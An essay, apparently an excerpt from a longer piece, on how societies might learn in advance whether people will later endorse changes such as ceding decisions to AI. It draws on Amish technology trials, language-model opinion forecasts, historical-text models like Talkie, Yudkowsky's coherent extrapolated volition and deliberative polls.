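The question of how far to trust people's approval of AI outputs became a public issue in November 2026. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to AI systems far more capable than people, and in many cases should. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Newsweek, Amodei distinguished between an AI system that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

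That distinction matters for approval as well as for power. Passengers can tell whether a driverless car got them home, regulators can count its crashes, and anyone who dislikes it can switch to a different car. People who approve of such a system have seen its results and can still change their minds. If an AI system set a country's economic policy, the results might take decades to appear, and citizens might depend on the same system to explain them. They would be like the customer with the dishwasher, who saw that the racks adjusted but didn't know there had been a cheaper machine.

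People could still reach that point through small decisions, approving of each one. Some of Claude's users already ask its permission for everyday choices and tell it that it knows better than they do. If people in a society gave an AI system more authority whenever they were satisfied with its work so far, they would be using their approval of tasks they could check as evidence about tasks they couldn't.

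## Can we find out sooner what people would endorse later?

People can use simulated hindsight to spot small mistakes, such as buying the wrong television, before they make them. For larger changes, they can run a trial, forecast how opinion will move, question a language model trained only on text written up to a certain date, or try to work out what everyone would want if they were better informed.

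### Trying a change first

A trial is the most direct method, because people judge something they have lived with. A good one has four steps:

1. Before the change, ask people what they think of it and keep their answers.
2. Introduce the change for everyone it would affect, with a fixed end date.
3. End the trial, and ask the same people again once they have gone back to the old arrangement.
4. Let them decide whether to bring the change back.

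The record is necessary because people forget what they used to think, as many Stockholmers did after they came to support the congestion charge. Everyone has to take part because a student who quits Instagram while their friends stay learns only what it is like to be left out. Ending the trial gives people a recent memory of both arrangements and shows that they can go back.

How long a trial should last depends on the harm. One January was enough to test the daylight saving law, but a trial of leaded petrol would have needed blood tests and many years. A trial also needs enough people to detect a rare harm. Suppose a new product kills one person in 500,000 each year. A one-year trial in a town of 50,000 would have about a 90% chance of recording no deaths from the product, even though it would kill nearly 700 people a year across the United States.

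The Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America who travel by horse and buggy, regularly hold something close to a trial of new technology. Nolt describes the process in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Each church district has about sixteen to twenty households. Twice a year, before communion, its members review their rules, which cover the technology they may own and use. When in doubt, they keep to custom, but where no custom exists, someone may use a new device for months or years before the others accept it or ask them to stop.

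In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones together. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes, which kept the telephone available but out of the house.

The Amish also reconsider a technology when it changes. Builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, and Nolt thinks most communities would gradually have accepted them if they had remained simple telephones. Opposition grew once the phones could reach the internet. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a substitute that one settlement developed for its roughly 100 construction crews. It is an ordinary telephone wired to a box that connects to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle. The crew shares it, everyone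 can hear the call, and it is deliberately awkward to carry.

The Amish also try to anticipate a technology's further uses. Some use inverters, which turn battery power into household current, but Peaceful Societies, a university website, reports a worry that the same current could run a television. The Amish have an unusual advantage in judging television, since they have been able to see its effects on their neighbours for decades.

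This practice works partly because members largely agree on what they want to protect. In *Amish Technology*, Wetmore (2007) writes that they choose technologies that reinforce values such as humility, equality and simplicity. A city whose residents disagree about their values could run the same trial and still not know what to conclude. Even the Amish don't agree completely. Ems often met people who owned mobile phones that their church forbade.

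The practice also doesn't prove that members are content with the results. Ems interviewed about 30 leading figures, who may be more satisfied than most. Ems also describes limited schooling, strict gender roles and the shunning of people the church expels. Those who liked the rules least may have left, just as people who hated the suburbs could move away before Pew's survey.

### Forecasting opinion

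If opinion moves predictably, people might not need to live with a change to learn what they will think of it. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tested this with the General Social Survey. For each of 16 questions, Ghenis gave a language model the past percentages and asked for a single number for a later year. In the main test, an OpenAI model saw figures up to 2010 and predicted 2024. These are some of the results, in per cent:

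| Opinion | 2010 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are not unsuited to politics | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Marijuana should be legal | 48 | 60 | 68 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44 | 46 | 60 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32 | 30 | 40 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33 | 31 | 25 |

The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for a baseline that assumed nothing would change after 2010. The model also got the direction right for 14 of the 15 opinions that moved, but 13 of the 15 percentages rose, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have done nearly as well. Ghenis acknowledges that the model's training data ran to 2021 and may have included surveys taken after 2010.

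A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Acceptance of same-sex relationships had risen for decades and stood at 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% chance that the figure would be between 66% and 72%. The actual figure was 55%, so a prediction of no change since 2021 would have had half the error.

Some of the fall may come from the survey's move from personal interviews to web forms. Ghenis suggests that the fall may be a temporary effect of an election year, and that it is more useful to forecast what people would value if they were richer, better informed and had time to deliberate. In 2024, 67% of the richest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relationships, compared with 43% of the poorest. But richer people also tend to have more education, and trust in other people fell between 2010 and 2024 while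 the country grew richer. If supporters of a long-run forecast can dismiss every reversal as temporary, no survey taken in their lifetime could show that the forecast was wrong.

Even an accurate forecast would predict only what people will say, not whether they will have good reasons for saying it. Ghenis accepts that a prediction about future values gives nobody the authority to impose them. A forecast could also help to make itself true if developers trained AI systems on it and a billion people then talked to those systems.

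### Questioning a model of the past

Nobody can tell the dead what happened later and ask whether they still object, but several groups have built language models that might stand in for them. They train a model only on texts written before a certain date and teach it to hold a conversation. A researcher can then describe a later event and ask the model to evaluate it.

Telling an ordinary chatbot to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't work well, because a model can't forget what it has learned. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare this to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 who can't un-know the war that followed. Their team's Ranke-4B models have cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

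Work on language models trained on historical text has grown quickly. *ProgressGym* (2024) offered 18 models based on nine centuries of text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tried a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, which cost about $1,440 to train. Its writing matched the style of the period better than a modern model's did, but made less sense. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford then trained a much larger model on English texts published before 1931, which they described in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

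Levine and colleagues checked Talkie's cutoff by measuring the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, as they should. Talkie's predictions are not very perceptive. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

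Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Talkie could give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of its model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced the leak to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which had passed their filter because the series began in 1789. Later values may also have leaked in, and they would be much harder to spot than a date. Talkie's developers also used a modern Claude model to judge its answers during training, so its way of answering is partly that of 2026.

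The models gave correct answers about surprisingly few events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it included the right year and a correct further detail. Talkie met this standard for 34.5% of events, and the best version of Luo and colleagues' own model met it for 6.2%. The events came from Wikipedia's timelines, which list what people now consider important, so a well-read person of 1913 might have missed many of them too.

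It is also unclear whose views the models reflect. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay by the historian Benjamin Breen, reports that when Breen asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. Asked who it was, Talkie usually described a man, often a Londoner, with an occupation such as physician, journalist or gentleman. Nearly 98% of the training text for Luo and colleagues' model came from books in Harvard's libraries, and farm labourers, servants and most women left far fewer books than such men.

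A single "view of the time" would be misleading even if the sources were balanced. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions about the period from 1831 to 1930, many of which specify who is answering. One is about the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. A colonial commission gave Macaulay the credit in 1882, but an Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had started it themselves. None of the models tested represented the past in a fully convincing way.

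Talking to such a model can still change how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict the moral judgements of either Talkie or a modern chatbot. Those who got Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. But Yakura and colleagues say that talking to a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed. These models are probably best used to suggest objections that historians can look for in real letters and newspapers.

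*ProgressGym* has a more ambitious aim: teaching AI systems how morality improves. It sets three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next change, and managing how AI systems and people influence each other's values. The third task addresses the circularity in forecasting. But a system that learns from nine centuries of change will learn the drift along with the progress unless someone can first tell it which changes were progress.

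### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on that rather than on their present wishes. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but leave him without the diamond. "Coherent" means that the system should act only where the improved wishes of different people agree.

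Judging a change as we would "if we knew more" has advantages that waiting to judge it does not. An informed judge would know from the start about hidden harms and the world people would otherwise have had, and would not have grown attached to the results.

It is difficult to find out sooner what people would endorse later, because the answer may depend on the order in which they learn things. Suppose someone starts out neutral about a change and hears one argument for it, worth 2 points, and one against it, worth 3. Like many people, they give half weight to arguments against the side they already favour. If they hear the argument for the change first, they end at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and support it. If they hear the same two arguments in the opposite order, they end at −3 + 1 = −2 and oppose it.

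Question order affects real people's answers. In a 1948 survey, just over a third of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. Among people who had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, nearly three quarters said so.

The order in which evidence arrives would not affect a perfect reasoner's beliefs. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the strengths of the separate pieces of evidence, and a product is the same in any order. No such rule exists for values, so two people can reason without mistakes and still end up wanting different things. Someone who spends a year driving before reading about road deaths may have acquired a taste for speed, while someone who reads about the deaths first may never want to drive.

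Yudkowsky expected that a person's improved wishes might scatter in this way, and wanted the system to hold back where they scattered widely. This is sensible, but it would leave the system little to act on if people's wishes scatter on most important questions. Nobody has built such a system, and people could not easily check its conclusions because they don't already know what they would think after learning everything.

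The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that people do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he suggests that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to discuss what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Participants in this *long reflection* could object to conclusions as they emerged. Hanson has replied that stopping everyone from acting for so long would require something like a world government, which might never give up its power. Values could also drift between the generations that began the discussion and those that finished it.

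The closest thing to evidence comes from much smaller exercises, such as the *deliberative polls* devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, spend a weekend questioning experts and one another, and then answer again. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls in the late 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about 52% to 84%. These results show that information and discussion can move opinion a long way in a weekend, but not where opinion would settle after a year or whether different briefings would have moved it elsewhere.

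### A shopkeeper in 1900

In 1900 the United States had about 8,000 cars and 76 million people. Suppose a shopkeeper in a small town wanted to know whether to welcome the car.

The town could have admitted fifty cars for a two-year trial. The shopkeeper would have seen dust, frightened horses and a doctor who reached patients sooner. The trial would not have shown anything that depended on millions of people driving, such as the suburbs and most of the deaths, or the effects of leaded petrol, which did not yet exist. By the mid-1920s the shopkeeper could have judged mass motoring from experience, but by then going back would have meant rearranging the town.

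The Amish dealt with this by reviewing the matter repeatedly and separating use from ownership. Most will ride in a car that somebody else drives but won't own one. An Amish publication quoted by Nolt says that using a car "is hardly wrong in itself" but that free use would scatter the family. Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on the Amish, also describes a fear that cars would pull the community apart. The Amish were largely right about the effect. The shopkeeper might have predicted the same effect and welcomed it, because scattered families would bring customers from twenty miles away.

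A forecaster would have had no data to work with, since regular national polls were more than thirty years away. If someone had foreseen Pew's 1999 survey, the shopkeeper would have learned that their great-grandchildren would be pleased with the car, but not that few of them would have known a street without traffic.

Researchers today could put the question to GPT-1900, a model trained on texts from before 1900. They would have to describe the modern car to it, and how they described it would affect the answer. The training data also includes few books by people like the farmers who dug ditches across the roads near Sacramento, so the answer would probably resemble the opinion of a doctor or a gentleman, who could hope to buy a car early.

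With full information, the shopkeeper would almost certainly have rejected leaded petrol, since alcohol could also stop engines from knocking. Like nearly everyone else, they would probably have wanted cars that were safer in a crash. Yudkowsky's system could act on wishes like these without anyone having to judge the car as a whole. But facts alone would not have settled whether a child or a driver had the better claim to the street. The shopkeeper's answer might have depended on whether they first heard about the patients whom doctors reached in time or the children whom drivers killed.
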